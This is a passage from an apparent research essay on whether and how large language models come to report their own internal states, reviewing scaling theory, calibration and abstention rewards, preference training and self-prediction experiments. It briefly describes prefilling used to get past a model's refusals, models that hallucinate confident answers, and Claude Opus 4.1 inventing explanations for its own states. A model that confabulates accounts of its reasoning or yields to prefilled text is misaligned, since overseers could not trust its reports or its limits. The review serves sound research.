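The argument so far doesn't explain why large models would differ from small ones. If pretraining doesn't reward self-report, models of every size should lack it. We need an account of the order in which models learn things to explain how a weak incentive could lead to an ability that only large models have.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed one. They conjecture that predicting text breaks down into many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given quantum or lacks it. Some quanta reduce the prediction error more than others, and well-trained models learn the most useful ones first. A larger model gets further down the same list. In the simplest version every quantum is equally helpful when it applies, so the order depends only on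 how often each one applies. They assume that the quantum at rank k helps on a share of tokens

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. If each quantum takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for about N/C of them. And if a model needs τ examples to learn a quantum, a text of D tokens teaches only those for which D·p_k is at least τ.

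Michaud and colleagues estimated α at about 0.083 from how prediction error falls with model size in the Pythia models, a family of open models trained on the same text. With that value, ζ(α+1) is about 12.6. The following table also uses two invented figures, 1,000 parameters per skill and 1,000 examples to learn each one.

| The skill helps on one token in | Rank | Parameters needed | Tokens of text needed |
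|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 57 | 57,000 | 1 million |
| 1 million | 33,000 | 33 million | 1 billion |
| 1 billion | 20 million | 20 billion | 1 trillion |

If reading its own state helped a model on one token in a billion, a model with seven billion parameters would never learn to do it, however long it trained, because more useful skills would fill its capacity first. A model with 32 billion parameters would learn it from a trillion tokens, well under the 5.9 trillion used to train Olmo 3. The ability would therefore appear only in the larger model, even though nobody trained the model for it and it rarely helps.

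If the skill in the example helped a thousand times less often, the model would have to be about 590 times larger. If it helped on only one token in a trillion, the training text would have to be 1,000 trillion tokens long. The strict form of the pretraining argument implies that self-report never helps, in which case no model would be large enough. The hypothesis can therefore explain a late ability only if self-report helps in pretraining and how often it helps falls within a fairly narrow range. Checking tokens against earlier predictions helps too often to explain a late ability, and the same seems true of modelling characters.

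A skill's priority in pretraining depends on how much prediction error it can still remove, as well as on how often it applies. A model that has learned to imitate talk about inner states already predicts such talk quite well, and access to its own internal states can improve on that only by saving computation. Self-report would therefore have a lower priority than the number of first-person reports in the text suggests.

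### How well the order-of-learning hypothesis has held up

Michaud and colleagues first confirmed the mechanism on an artificial task. They trained small networks on 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks failed at each subtask below a rough threshold of size or data and succeeded above it, and they learned the subtasks roughly from most to least frequent. The total error still fell smoothly because it averaged over many small jumps.

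The evidence from language is weaker. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* groups tokens that a small Pythia model seemed to predict by the same means, and measures how quickly the groups shrink with rank. The exponent was about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, where the theory predicted −1.08. The error on most individual tokens fell at several model sizes instead of at one. The paper describes the assumption that everything comes in discrete pieces as probably its riskiest. A power law in the total error doesn't confirm the theory, since other mechanisms could produce it too. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* covers work that traces the same law to superposition, the way networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting them overlap.

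*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) concludes from real pretraining runs that a rarely rewarded skill can have a critical model size. It tracked how four OLMo-2 models compared named things, a skill for which ordinary text contains few useful examples. All four began with crude rules based first on frequency and then on position. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters kept the position rule and never learned the task. The 13-billion model switched to the correct method after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model switched earlier and became more accurate. For self-report, the crude rule could be imitation, which may work well enough that small models never move beyond it.

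Two other findings make it harder to identify a clear size threshold for self-report. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes models of the same size that either solved a task reliably or failed entirely, depending on the random numbers they started from. Larger models were more likely to succeed. In saved training checkpoints of Pythia models in five sizes, with ten different starting points for each size, abilities also appeared suddenly and at random moments in training. If self-report behaves like this, finding it only in the largest of nine models doesn't locate a threshold, because another training run of a smaller model might have succeeded. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives from the same theory that model size and the amount of distinct text together limit the number of skills a model learns, and that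 rereading the same text doesn't teach a rare skill it hardly contains.

The assumption that skills are independent has drawn the most criticism. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy of dependencies might be more realistic, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) focuses its criticism on the independence assumption. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "domino" model, in which learning one skill can set off the next, and finds that its predictions fit published scaling results somewhat better, though it doesn't claim that the model fully describes them. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. Answering a question about an injected thought plausibly combines several skills, such as understanding what an injection is, detecting the disturbance and phrasing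 the answer in the first person. The ability could then appear late because its components do, however often it would reduce the training loss.

### Has anyone tested it for self-report?

Michaud and colleagues point out that one could forecast a capability by estimating how often the skill behind it would help to predict the training text. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for self-report. Making one would be hard because researchers would first have to find the tokens that a model predicts better by reading its own activations.

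The closest evidence concerns the order of learning within one model. Rubin and colleagues could read the trace of an injection in Olmo 3 long before the model could name the sentence. We would expect this order if the architecture produces the trace automatically and the model learns to put it into words only after other skills. But the study didn't test how often reporting the trace is useful. Atkinson and colleagues saw a similar delay in fine-tuning, where models made choices that reflected new preferences long before they could describe those preferences accurately. The accurate descriptions then emerged sharply. They compare this to grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has fitted its training examples, but think the mechanism is different. Their models were learning from examples of choices, so the delay is weak evidence about rare rewards in pretraining text.

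Researchers could test this hypothesis directly by training models of several sizes on text in which a known share of the first-person reports depends on the model's activations. To create such reports, they could inject a concept while the model reads a passage and make the next sentence name that concept. If the hypothesis is right, increasing the share should let smaller models learn to report their internal states, and even the largest model should fail to learn this when the share is zero.

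Results on base models suggest that the explanation will differ between kinds of self-report. Base models can often locate a disturbed sentence, but *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that the circuit for detecting injected concepts was absent before post-training. The order in which pretraining teaches skills can't explain an ability that appears only after pretraining.

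## How post-training could reward self-access indirectly

Pretraining scores a model on words that somebody else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer and is scored on how good that answer is. If a user asks ten models for the title of an obscure dissertation and only two know it, those two should give the title and the other eight should say they don't know. The best reply to the same question therefore depends on what each model knows.

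A model with an internal signal of which of these groups it belonged to would therefore score higher, even if nobody rewarded self-report directly. Perez and Long (2023) made an early version of this argument in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*. They proposed deliberately training models to answer questions about themselves, but suspected that ordinary training had already produced some "proto-introspective" abilities. Their main example was a model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, which probably involves assessing the strength of its internal evidence.

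If nobody tampers with the network, its activations depend only on the text and the parameters. For a given model, the question therefore determines whether the model can answer it, and RL could in principle teach the model a long list of rules, such as answering questions about heads of state and declining questions about dissertations. But the list would have to cover every topic, and further training would make it out of date by adding or erasing knowledge. A model that could read an internal signal of whether it has found an answer would not need the list. If post-training rewards self-access, it is probably because reading the internal state is a simpler way to get a score that the model could also reach in other ways.

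### Abstaining when unsure

Take a test that gives 1 point for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". If the model would get a question right with probability p, answering it earns on average

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

Answering has a positive expected score only if p, the model's chance of being right, is above 0.75. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Answering averages 0.6 points on the reliable questions and −1.8 on the unreliable ones, so a model that always answers averages −0.6 overall. A model that never answers gets 0, and one that answers only the reliable questions averages +0.3 over all the questions.

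The penalty determines how much the model gains by telling the two halves apart:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Always answering | Never answering | Answering only reliable questions | Gain from self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.45 | none |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 9 | −3.00 | 0 | 0 | none |

The last column compares selective answering with the best strategy that treats all questions alike. If there is no penalty for errors, the model earns 0.3 points on average even for answering an unreliable question, so it should always answer and self-knowledge adds nothing. At a penalty of 9, the model only breaks even on its reliable questions, so it would do just as well to answer none.

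In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the tests developers use to compare their models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else. They prove that under this rule abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about its chances. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined graded this way, and the tenth could still rate a partly invented answer above an admission of ignorance. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

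Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and take off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering pays only if the model's chance of being right is above t. A penalty of 3 corresponds to t = 0.75. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

If Kalai and colleagues are right about the tests, rewards for abstention are a weak explanation for abilities that models already have. Tests are not training data, but developers want their models to do well on them, and the rewards used in training have often had the same form. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a paper from MIT, states that almost all successful uses of RL for reasoning have scored answers as right or wrong. Such training does not reward a model for learning when to abstain, and it may even damage existing self-knowledge. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's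 measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after RL. We should expect pretraining to produce good calibration, because a base model that gave a probability of 90% to answers that were right 70% of the time could improve its training score by lowering those probabilities.

The abstention example suggests why such a reward, where it exists, might affect stronger models more. With the penalty fixed at 3, the value of self-knowledge depends on the share of questions on which the model is reliable. At a share of 5%, self-knowledge adds only 0.03 points per question, because a model that never answers loses almost nothing. It adds 0.30 points at 50% and 0.45 at 75%, but only 0.09 at 95%, where always answering is nearly as good. These figures are calculated for an invented test, and developers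 can strengthen the incentive for a model that is reliable on nearly every question by asking harder ones.

Researchers were training models to recognise the limits of their knowledge well before the injection experiments, as Kadavath and colleagues did in 2022. Lindsey also cites Lin and colleagues, who taught GPT-3 to express calibrated confidence in words and found that the skill carried over moderately well to unfamiliar kinds of questions. Cheng and colleagues built a separate dataset for each model, containing the questions it got wrong, and taught the model to decline them. Sharing one dataset would have taught some models to say "I don't know" to questions they could answer. According to Perez and Long, OpenAI used this kind of training to get ChatGPT to tell users when it was unsure.

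A model can still abstain successfully without introspection. If a separate circuit recognises names, as the case study by Lindsey and others suggested, the model can abstain just because a name is unfamiliar. Suppose familiarity sorts 90% of the questions in each half correctly. With a penalty of 3, the model then earns 0.18 points per question, 60% of the possible 0.30, without checking what it can retrieve. Only the remaining 0.12 could reward closer access to its own state. A system with no self-access can even avoid hallucinating entirely. Kalai and colleagues mention one that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

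### Rewards for stated confidence and honest reports

Developers can also reward a model for saying how sure it is. In the method that *Beyond Binary Rewards* proposes, the model reasons, answers and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward combines the usual score for correctness with a Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of probability estimates. In its penalty form, the Brier score takes off (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is

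p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The average Brier penalty is smallest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its actual chance of being right, p. If p is 0.3, the average penalty is 0.57 when the model claims 90% confidence and 0.21 when it claims 30%.

If the model from the abstention example always gave 60% confidence, its average accuracy, it would lose 0.24 points per question. If it gave 90% for the reliable questions and 30% for the others, it would lose 0.15. Knowing which questions it answers reliably would therefore reduce its loss by 0.09 points per question, even if wrong answers carry no extra penalty. The paper reports that this training improved accuracy and calibration together, whereas rewarding correctness alone often worsens calibration and leads to more false answers in other domains. Weighting answers by the model's stated confidence improved accuracy further.

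However, the model states its confidence after writing out its reasoning, which anyone can read. Any competent reader would doubt an answer whose derivation changes direction three times. The stated confidence may therefore be accurate and still fail Lindsey's internality criterion, because the model can infer it from its own text. Perez and Long anticipated this problem and suggested limiting how much step-by-step thinking a model may do before it answers a question about itself, so that it can't write at length on a topic and judge its competence from the result. Another safeguard would be to have a different model of similar ability estimate confidence from the finished reasoning. If its estimates were just as good, the training would have improved the first model's judgement of text, with no evidence that it improved access to its activations.

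OpenAI has gone further and rewarded honest self-report directly, in a method it calls "confessions". After the main answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. The reward for this report depends only on its honesty, so admitting a violation doesn't lower the model's reward. But a grader can reward only what it can check, and it checks such a report mostly against the record of what the model wrote and did. A model can learn to describe that record honestly without reading its own activations. Both methods also come from outside Anthropic, so they illustrate what such a reward could look like but can't by themselves explain the Claude results.

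### Noticing words that somebody else supplied

Post-training may also reward a model for keeping track of what it intended. On some systems a user can write the opening words of the assistant's reply, which is called prefilling. People use it to get round a model's rules, for example by starting the reply with agreement to a request the model would normally refuse. Developers train models to resist this, and Lindsey describes the Claude assistant as reasonably good at recognising words that are out of character and changing course. To do that, a model has to judge whether it would have written those words itself, and the answer can differ between two models given the same reply.

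A model judging whether words in its answer are its own could work out from the text alone what it would have said, or it could compare the words with the prediction it computed just before them. Lindsey's experiment with replaced answers suggests that Opus 4.1 makes this comparison to some extent, because injecting the matching concept into its earlier activations made it more likely to claim a random word as its own. The text was the same with and without the injection, so a judgement based on the text alone would not have changed. The effect also depended on injecting the concept that matched the word, so the disturbance alone doesn't explain it.

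Opus 4.1 then made up reasons for having thought of the word. One explanation was plausible enough that the model stated it with confidence, and another was so strange that the model withdrew its claim. The model's judgment about its intention therefore depended on its internal state, but its explanation of that state was made up.

The model made this check without being told to introspect. Lindsey suggests that the check may be particularly valuable to post-trained models because it helps them detect prefilled text. But post-training is unlikely to be its only source, since comparing words with earlier predictions already helps a model in pretraining. It also doesn't seem to be the ability that detects injected thoughts. In Opus 4.1, the check on intended words responded most to injections slightly past the middle of the network. The model detected injected thoughts best about two thirds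 of the way through, where injection had little effect on the check. Lindsey infers that the two abilities use different mechanisms. If so, training a model to resist prefilling would not automatically teach it to notice an injected thought.

### Catching errors in long reasoning

Reasoning models write long chains of steps before they answer, and RL rewards the final result. A model that spots a mistake and goes back will score better than one that builds on it. A reader can find most such mistakes in the text. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably got the right answer by spelling the word out and checking each letter. Anyone reading the text could check those steps, so a reward for careful re-reading is enough to explain the improvement.

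Access to internal states would help when a model's uncertainty doesn't show in its text. For example, a model might write that a treaty was signed in 1659 after giving that year a probability of 0.41 and 1648 a probability of 0.39. The sentence looks as certain as any other. A different model reading it would have to rely on its own knowledge of the treaty, but the model that wrote it could in principle detect the near tie, because later layers and later tokens can draw on the activations from that point. If the rest of the argument depended on the date, it would be useful to check that step first.

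Long chains contain many more such places than short answers do, and RL on long chains has taken up a growing share of training since early 2025. This incentive should therefore be strongest in recent models. So far this is only an argument about what would be useful, but Lindsey's method could test it. If a reasoning model consults its earlier predictions, injecting the concept of the written date just before the date appears should make the model less likely to go back and check it.

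### What each stage of training changed

If rewards for a model's own answers produced the ability to detect injections, base models should lack it and it should appear during RL. Base models do lack it. Lindsey tested several base Claude models, which often claimed to detect an injection when there was none, and their net scores never rose above zero. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found the same for the base version of Gemma3-27B. It said yes on 42.3% of control trials and on 39.5% to 41.7% of injected trials at strengths up to 4, so its answers did not distinguish the two.

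The paper then followed OLMo-3.1-32B through post-training, using versions the Allen Institute saved after pretraining, SFT, DPO and RL and later released. Discrimination, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, was −11.5 points after SFT and +9.8 after DPO, when false positives were close to zero. The negative figure may come from the grading rather than from injection making the model less likely to report one. The grader counts a garbled reply as a no, and strong injections garble some replies, so a model that says yes indiscriminately will have fewer yes answers on injected trials than on controls.

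To find out which part of DPO mattered, the researchers ran their own short training on the SFT version of OLMo. They used 5,000 preference pairs, went through them once and adjusted only small add-on modules. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly the loss levels off. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

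| Training of OLMo-3.1-32B | Discrimination (points) | Injections both detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| Another method that contrasts the two answers | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO on the base model, without SFT | +8.4 | 2.4% |
| DPO with half of the pairs swapped at random | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| Developers' SFT version, no further training | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
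| SFT on the rejected answers | −16.2 | 4.6% |
| DPO with every pair swapped | −21.8 | 1.0% |

Discrimination seems to depend on the contrast between a better and a worse answer. SFT on the preferred answers alone did not help, and randomly swapping the labels removed nearly all of the discrimination.

The last column shows a much smaller difference. After SFT on the preferred answers, the model still detected and named the concept on 4.6% of injected trials, about two thirds of the rate after DPO. DPO mainly changed how the model behaves when nothing has been injected. It learned to say no reliably in those cases, which made an occasional yes informative. This agrees with the circuit the paper describes, in which an injection overrides a default "no". It would also explain why base models can locate a disturbed sentence when the question assumes there is one, but fail when asked whether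 there is one.

It is unclear why ordinary preference pairs would teach a model this, and the paper did not identify the mechanism. One possible reason is that preference training, unlike SFT, also lowers the probability of bad answers, which often contain groundless claims. The answer format matters as well. Gemma detected injections best in the usual conversation between a user and an assistant. With the roles reversed or removed, detection was lower but false positives stayed at zero. When the question was part of a story or a dialogue between named characters, the model also claimed injections that had not happened. Post-training mostly shapes the assistant's replies, so a skill it taught should be most reliable there.

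If a specific demand such as abstention were responsible, some kinds of preference pairs should matter far more than others. The researchers divided the pairs into eight domains, including mathematics, code, science and safety. Discrimination stayed between +8.3 and +14.2 whichever domain they left out. Training on a single domain gave between +3.8 and +14.9, and multilingual pairs gave the highest figure, matching the full mixture. In the main text, the researchers conclude that every domain is sufficient and none is necessary, but in the table caption they state that no domain is sufficient. The doubtful case is safety, since training on safety pairs alone gave +3.8, with an uncertainty of ±2.7.

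These results suggest that contrastive training plays a role and that the ability doesn't come from abstention or any other single demand. They don't test whether rewarding a model's own answers matters, because DPO isn't RL in the strict sense. The pairs came from a fixed dataset, so the model never received a score for an answer it had just written. The researchers also ran DPO on the Gemma base model with pairs from the same dataset, which the Allen Institute had built for OLMo. Those preferences can't have been tailored to what Gemma knew, but discrimination still rose from −2.7 to +4.6 at the best value of β. But the effect is fragile. At a larger β, Gemma's discrimination was −4.9, and OLMo's gain also disappeared when β was too high.

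An indirect reward for self-access should show up during RL. The comparison includes OLMo's final version, which went through RL after DPO, but the paper identifies preference training as the critical stage and attributes no separate effect to RL. The Gemma results are harder to explain, because the finished Gemma3-27B scores +38.2, about eight times the best score from the researchers' own DPO runs. They suspect that Google's post-training included stages or data they could not reproduce. Those could include RL on the model's own answers, or simply more preference training.

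### Training models to deny internal states

Post-training can also discourage self-report. Perez and Long noted that developers may reward a model for statements that match the developers' own beliefs about AI consciousness, and that a company selling a romantic chatbot may profit if it claims to have feelings. They recommended discarding any training example in which the model makes a claim about such states. Many assistants have instead learned to answer questions about their thoughts with a stock denial, and a question about an injected thought can prompt the same response.

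Gemma's detection rate rose after its refusal behaviour was removed, which fits this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a search for the same effect with preference training. Five finished models with 8 to 32 billion parameters were each trained on about 1,000 pairs at a time, with different content in each set.

In one set of preference pairs, the preferred answers claimed a functional counterpart to a human state, such as "something in me plays the same role", and the rejected answers stressed that the speaker was only an AI. Training on these pairs improved discrimination in all five models at an injection strength of 2. Pairs that rewarded outright claims of inner states improved it in four of the five, and false positives stayed near zero with both sets. Pairs that rewarded an emotional tone also raised the detection rate, but they made false positives far more common.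 SFT on the same material often produced models that claimed injections indiscriminately.

Another set of pairs rewarded tentative wording such as "perhaps" over firm statements, and it had no effect. If the ability came from training models to express uncertainty, we might have expected some gain. The test is weak, though, because the pairs rewarded the model for sounding unsure on every topic, whether or not it had reason to be.

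Preference training can improve self-report by teaching a model to say no when there is nothing to report, but it can also impair self-report by training that answer so strongly that the model says no even when there is something to report. Which effect is larger depends on the examples the developer chooses. A model that reports few injections may be less able to detect them than other models, or its developer may have trained it more heavily to deny having thoughts.

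### More capability or more post-training

Indirect rewards could explain why Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, even if there is no capability threshold. The newest models may have had more post-training than the older ones, or a different kind. Capability could still matter, because a reward can only strengthen signals that the network already computes, and those signals may be better in stronger models. The finding that larger models are better calibrated supports this.

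The helpful-only variants of the Claude models share the production models' pretraining, so differences between them come from post-training. Anthropic puts less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty when it trains these variants. Unlike the production version of Opus 4, the helpful-only version sometimes claimed to detect a thought when there was none, most often about an apple or an elephant. This suggests that ordinary assistant training, perhaps its honesty component in particular, is part of why the production model's claims to detect a thought are informative.

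The OLMo experiment holds model size constant and shows that post-training alone can produce some discrimination where there was none. The reverse experiment would give models of several sizes identical post-training. Rivera and Africa's detection training comes closest to this, and size explained little of the difference between their models. But they rewarded correct detection directly. An indirect reward pushes the network toward detection much more weakly, and small models may need the stronger push.

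## Whether the need to model oneself rewards self-access

An agent is a model that works through a long task in many steps, often using tools. It has to decide whether to do a job itself or delegate it, how much of a limited budget the job will take, and whether its plan depends on something it usually gets wrong. An agent that can predict its own behaviour should make these decisions better. Training on long tasks might therefore reward a model for consulting its own processing, even if nobody asks it for a self-report. This would mainly affect capable models, because developers have little reason to train a model on tasks it can never finish.

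This argument assumes that self-prediction improves an agent's results, that reading or simulating its own processing is a good way for an agent to predict itself, and that only capable models are given tasks where this matters. The second assumption is the weakest, because a model could also predict itself using fixed facts it has learned about itself.

### What an agent gains from predicting itself

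Suppose an agent has to convert a company's old programs, half of them written in Python and half in COBOL, a language from 1959. Converting a file takes the agent one hour, and repairing a failed conversion takes six more. Handing the file to a specialist takes three. If p is the agent's chance of success, doing the file itself costs on average

1 + 6(1 − p) hours

which is less than three hours if p is above two thirds. Say p is 0.95 for Python files and 0.40 for COBOL files.

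| How the agent decides | Average hours per file |
|---|---|
| Hands over every file | 3.00 |
| Does every file itself | 2.95 |
| Does the Python files, hands over the COBOL files | 2.15 |
| Foresees correctly which files it will fail on | 1.65 |

To save the first 0.80 hours, the agent needs to know only that it is bad at COBOL. It could learn this from feedback in training or from articles about language models, without looking at its own activations. Perfect foresight about each file would save at most another half-hour, and part of that saving would come from the files themselves, since any programmer can see that a long file without comments is risky. The figures are invented, but self-access can add only the savings that remain after the agent has used its general knowledge of itself and what it can see in the task.

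No experiment seems to have measured how much better agents plan or delegate when they predict themselves better, so this premise rests on its plausibility. The claim about capable models is similarly untested, and the OLMo model that began to detect injections after ordinary preference training is evidence against its importance. Agent training might strengthen this ability, but the ability can emerge without it.

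### Predicting one's own answer

Binder and colleagues tested whether models can predict their own answers. They gave a model a short prompt, such as the start of a sentence to complete, and recorded its answer. In a separate conversation, they asked the model a hypothetical question about the same prompt, such as what the second character of its answer would be. They also asked whether an answer would be an even number, or whether it would favour making money. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

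Before fine-tuning, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six datasets and tested it on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

A second model was then trained on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B, trained on its own behaviour, predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time, although it was the stronger model. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 training examples.

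The trained models also learned how likely their different answers were, although the training examples showed only each model's most likely answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it predicted itself perfectly, then when asked for the second character of its answer, it would say "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. Binder and colleagues measured the average gap between the predicted and actual frequencies on questions of this kind. For Llama, the gap fell from 23.0 points before training to 8.7 after self-prediction training, but only to 21.3 after training on the other model's behaviour.

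The last main experiment changed the model's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. Fine-tuning the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions, also shifted its answers to other prompts. Where its answers had shifted, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. Stored facts about its old behaviour would have been out of date, so this is the best evidence in the study that the model was doing more than recalling such facts.

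Binder and colleagues suggest that self-simulation explains these results. Asked for the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount", the network might first compute the word it would write, "Fuji", and in later layers compute that the second letter is "u", without ever writing the word. The prediction would then come from the same machinery that normally produces the answer, so it would change whenever the answer changes and would also reflect less likely answers. The hypothesis fits all three results, but Binder and colleagues did not look inside the network for the two steps.

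A simpler account is that fine-tuning taught the models to ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and answer a plain two-step question about the second letter of the mountain's name. Models answer such questions on other topics, for example when they name the capital of the country where the Danube rises without first writing "Germany". On this account, the model needs no idea of itself, and Llama has an advantage in predicting its own answers only because its answer to the first step is, by definition, the right one.

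This account is hard to distinguish from self-simulation, and the two may be the same. Either way, the model can easily access its own answer, which would be useful to an agent. But as Singh and colleagues object, the model need not represent that answer as a state of its own.

### Where self-simulation stops working

The trained models failed when the response they had to predict was long. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when Binder and colleagues asked for the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. We should expect this if the models simulate themselves. A network can compute a one-word answer partway through its layers and use the remaining layers to work out a property of it. Writing a review takes hundreds of passes through the whole network, because each word depends on the words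 before it.

They also had no advantage in predicting whether a user's hint or a doubtful "Are you sure?" would change their answers. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, reached 76.5%. The training didn't help much with other kinds of self-knowledge either. On a broad test of what models know about themselves and their situation, only one task improved consistently, and that task closely resembled the training. The training also didn't clearly improve a model's coordination with copies of itself, which an agent working in a team of copies would need.

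These failures weaken the argument from agents considerably. Self-prediction should be most useful for tasks that take hours and thousands of words, and a single pass through the network can't simulate those. An agent can write out a trial run, but by then it has done much of the work, and another model could read the trial run and draw the same conclusions. For long tasks, an agent seems more likely to plan using learned facts such as "I tend to forget to run the tests".

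An experiment on GPT-5.2 in *Me, Myself, and π* might seem to show that a model can foresee long reasoning. The researchers gave the model ethical dilemmas with two options and compared three estimates of its choice:

- p, how often it chose each option after reasoning in writing
- p′, its prediction, without written reasoning, of what it would eventually choose
- p\*, its choice when it had to decide immediately

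The paper measures the distance between the estimates by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical. The prediction (p′) diverged much less from the reasoned choice (p) than the immediate choice (p\*) did. The paper concludes that models have hidden access to their long-term behaviour.

Its own analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, suggests a less striking explanation. When the prompt asked for a prediction, the last token drew information from more of the dilemma at layer 60, where the answers to the two prompts diverged. Transferring this wider attention pattern to the run with the immediate choice accounted for 23.9% of the difference. The researchers suspect that the wider pattern leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, in which case the model need not have foreseen its reasoning. Someone asked what they would decide after a good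 night's sleep may likewise just think a little harder about the question now.

### How a similar model can pass for the self

Llama could be better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's answers without having any access to itself. Suppose Llama completes "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" and GPT-4o completes it with "Everest". If GPT-4o has to predict the second character of Llama's answer and works from its own completion, it will wrongly answer "v". Another Llama model with the same design and training text but different random starting parameters would probably also write "Fuji" and correctly answer "u", though it has no access to the first model's activations. In this case the first model's advantage over GPT-4o comes from similarity, and a model is always more similar to itself than to any other model.

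Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, set out to separate similarity from self-access. They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in their random starting point. Their first experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in a single feature, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". For each pair they measured the model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigned:

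Δdirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the model in words which sentence was better English, or whether each sentence was acceptable, and computed a second preference, Δmeta, from the probabilities of its two possible replies. With forced-choice questions they averaged over both orders of the sentences. For models A and B they then calculated

r(A, B) = correlation of A's Δmeta with B's Δdirect

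If a model uses its own probabilities when it judges a sentence, its judgments should correlate more strongly with those probabilities than with another model's, even when the two models are nearly identical.

A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a version with a different random start, a base or post-trained version of the same model, or another model in its family. Only the correlations with unrelated models were significantly lower, by about 0.03. Once Song and colleagues controlled for how similar two models' probabilities were, the correlation between a model's judgements and its own probabilities, r(A, A), was slightly lower than they would have expected. All the correlations were weak, at most 0.25, although most models judged the sentences accurately both in words and by their probabilities.

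A second experiment gave models the start of a text and two possible next words. Two of its four datasets consisted of grammatical nonsense and randomly ordered words, which have no correct answer for the models to agree on. This left more room for a model's own preferences to show, but the result was the same.

The finding has limits, because "Which is the better English sentence?" is a question about English. A model can answer it properly from its knowledge of grammar and has no reason to check its own probabilities. Binder and colleagues, by contrast, asked models about themselves and trained them to answer. Both studies found little self-access in untrained models on such tasks, but their conclusions differ on what training adds. Song and colleagues suspect that similarity explains at least part of the gain in Binder and colleagues' study, whose model pairs came from GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5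 and Llama 70B, none of which is a near twin of another. A stronger test would be to train a near twin of Llama on Llama's behaviour and see whether it predicts that behaviour as well as Llama does.

Lindsey reads both studies as showing that a model is better at modelling itself than at modelling others because it has access to its own learned abstractions. He does not think either study demonstrates explicit awareness of the model's own processing. This seems right. If an agent's own abstractions let it predict itself fairly well without monitoring its processing, such monitoring would add little for training to reward.

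### Explaining one's own computations

Researchers have also asked whether models can learn to describe their own internal workings. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used interpretability tools to obtain correct answers to three kinds of question, then fine-tuned models to give those answers.

Some questions were about the effect of replacing activations. The researchers ran a model on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. Qwen3-8B, trained on questions about itself, predicted the outcome exactly in 64.0% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same questions about Qwen, did so in 54.1%, and Qwen without this training in 5.0%.

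Another kind concerned whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change the model's answer. Qwen predicted its own behaviour correctly in 83.4% of cases, Llama predicted Qwen's in 58.1%, and untrained Qwen was right in 8.9%. The untrained model said that its answer would change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had built the test so that about half of the answers did change.

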